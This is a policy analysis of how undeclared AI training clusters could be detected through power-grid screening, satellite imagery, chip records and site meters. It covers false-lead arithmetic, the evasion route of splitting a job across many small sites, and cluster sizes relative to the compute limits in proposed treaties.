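Suppose a country has one undeclared cluster, and utilities screen their customers for large, flat loads. The screen flags 90% of clusters and 20% of ordinary sites with similar power use. Investigators then check the flagged sites against a second source, such as chip-purchase records, which flags 80% of clusters and 5% of ordinary sites.

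| | Cluster of 10 MW | Cluster of 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sites of similar size | 2,000 | 40 |
| False leads from the power screen | 400 | 8 |
| Chance that a given lead is the cluster | 0.2% | 10% |
| False leads left after the second source | 20 | 0.4 on average |
| Chance that a remaining lead is the cluster | 3.5% | 64% |

The same screen, with the same accuracy, produces 50 times as many false leads at 10 MW because there are 50 times as many ordinary sites. The calculation is simplest in odds:

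odds after a check = odds before × (share of clusters flagged ÷ share of ordinary sites flagged)

The power screen multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, and the second source multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. Together they multiply the odds by 72. At 200 MW, that turns odds of 1 to 40 into 1.8 to 1, which would justify an inspection. At 10 MW, it turns odds of 1 to 2,000 into about 1 to 28. Twenty inspections might be acceptable in a country that has agreed to them, but probably not in one that objects to each visit. Requiring both sources to agree also lowers the chance of catching the cluster from 90% to 72%.

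The second source helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the power screen. Power records and satellite images measure different things, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent, but a refrigerated warehouse could easily look suspicious in both because it has a flat load and a row of chillers. If half of the ordinary sites that the power screen flagged also looked suspicious in the images, investigators would have 200 false leads at 10 MW and four at 200 MW. The chance that a remaining lead was the cluster would fall to 0.4% and 15%, respectively. Chip-purchase records complement power data better because a warehouse operator has no reason to buy thousands of AI chips, although the operator of an ordinary data centre might.

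The example also assumes that a cluster exists. If there were only a 10% chance of one, a 200 MW lead that passed both independent checks would have about a 15% chance of being the cluster, instead of 64%. An authority can partly offset this lower probability by keeping a list of sites it has already inspected. If inspectors had cleared 1,500 of the 2,000 ordinary 10 MW sites, the power screen would produce 100 false leads instead of 400. Inspectors would have to revisit a cleared site if its load or declared business changed.

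### Splitting a job among sites

A developer can also split one training job across several sites, each with a much smaller load. Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres, although those sites were large and had very fast connections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000. By their figures, this turns one load of about 120 MW into 20 loads of 6 MW, each below the size at which satellite detection has worked in tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that many small inference deployments could together rival a single large one without any of them being big enough to notice. In comments quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI also says that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

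This raises the developer's costs and lowers efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government would accept an extra 30%, but they chose that figure as an illustration and did not calculate it. Rahman (2026) estimated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training across many small sites with ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place. That estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments. If most of the extra cost went to chips, the job's total electricity use would rise even as the load at each site fell.

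More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each site has a probability *p* of being found, and the discoveries are independent, the probability of finding at least one of *n* sites is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an authority had a 5% chance of finding each of 20 sites, a number made up for illustration, and each discovery were independent, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Real discoveries wouldn't be independent. An employee or supplier who knew about several sites could expose them all, while someone who happened to visit one building might learn nothing about the others.

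The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty, relies more on people and chip records than on power for this reason. The draft originally required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that adding a limit on the chips' total memory would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. A frontier-scale job would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI is defending its own proposal, but it is hard to see how a developer could hide so many sites and workers for long.

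Splitting a job across sites hides it less well from a trusted meter at each site than from measurements taken elsewhere on the grid. The chips within a site would still have to synchronise, so their power draw could still pulse. If 100,000 H100s would produce a 39 MW swing, 5,000 would produce a swing of about 2 MW on a load of about 6.5 MW. That is probably too small to trace from across the grid, but a meter at the site would record a swing that is the same share of the load as in the full cluster. However, an inspector would have to find the site before attaching a meter.

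### Size and access together

An observer's chance of noticing a cluster depends on the observer's access as well as the cluster's size. In the table, "measured" means the result was obtained at real sites, "modelled" means it comes from a simulation or statistical estimate, and "judged" means it rests on reasoning without a direct test. All entries apply to cases where nobody is actively hiding the site or its activity.

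| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Public data only | Utility cooperation | Trusted meter at a known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (100 MW) | Researchers regularly find sites this large (**measured**) | A utility traced power swings to one 100 MW data centre, but not to training (**measured**, one case) | Training pulse detectable in at least 96% of records (**modelled**) |
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Satellite classifier found every site above this size in its sample (**measured**, one study) | Load visible, but hundreds of other data centres are as large (**modelled**) | Pulse probably detectable (**judged**) |
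| 1,000 (1 MW) | Satellite classifier missed the sites nearest this size (**measured**, four sites) | Load resembles a hospital or cold store (**judged**) | Pulse probably detectable if one job dominates the load (**judged**) |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | No distinctive equipment outside (**judged**) | Too many similar customers (**judged**) | Pulse possibly detectable, if other equipment doesn't mask it (**judged**) |

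The first measured entry doesn't show that Epoch AI would find an unannounced site, because most of the companies it tracks announce theirs. The meter column extends one simulated result to smaller sites, where a lift or a large air conditioner could account for much more of the variation in load. That column is also about recognising training at a site, not finding the site, so a good result there can't make up for a poor one in the other two columns.

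A test would be easiest to arrange for the utility cooperation column. A utility could remove the names from its records, mix in the load histories of a few known clusters, and ask analysts to identify the clusters. There appears to be no published test of this kind, so most of the column rests on judgement.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Researchers could settle some of these disputes. Larger public experiments would show how much efficiency a frontier-scale job loses when it is split among small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss will be minimal, so that their proposals still work if it is, and they conclude that an agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If the loss turned out to be large enough to make splitting impractical, large power loads would be a much better guide to large training runs. An audit of chip sales could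 replace the guess that about a million chips are unaccounted for.

Wasil and colleagues describe energy monitoring as something a government can do without permission, while Koopmanschap and Barten say it requires the utility's cooperation. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since both are right about the method they have in mind. A government can steal grid data without permission, but it needs the utility's cooperation to search billing records routinely.

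The remaining disagreement is about which clusters are worth finding, and better measurements can't settle it. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, these clusters would take the following times to reach the two limits:

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
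|---|---|---|
| 100 | 146 days | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 146 days |

Under the higher limit, a violator would need something like 100,000 H100s to finish within half a year, and power draw is a useful way to look for a cluster that large if it is all in one place. Under the lower limit, 100 H100s would be enough, and they would draw about as much power as a supermarket. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lower limit, which almost by itself explains its attention to chip tracking. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, and say governments might reasonably limit their attention to hundreds of thousands.

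A rule restricting research would apply to even smaller clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances required less computing power than eight H100s, which fit in a single server drawing about 10 kW. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and power records could not do so.

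The cluster size that matters can also change after a treaty takes effect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. Combined with a 40% annual improvement in chips' energy efficiency, this means a training run that needs 100 MW would need only about 6 MW two years later. A search based on power would therefore soon stop working for a government that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. It would work for longer if the government is concerned mainly with the most capable models, because developers who want to stay ahead have reason to keep using the largest clusters they can get.
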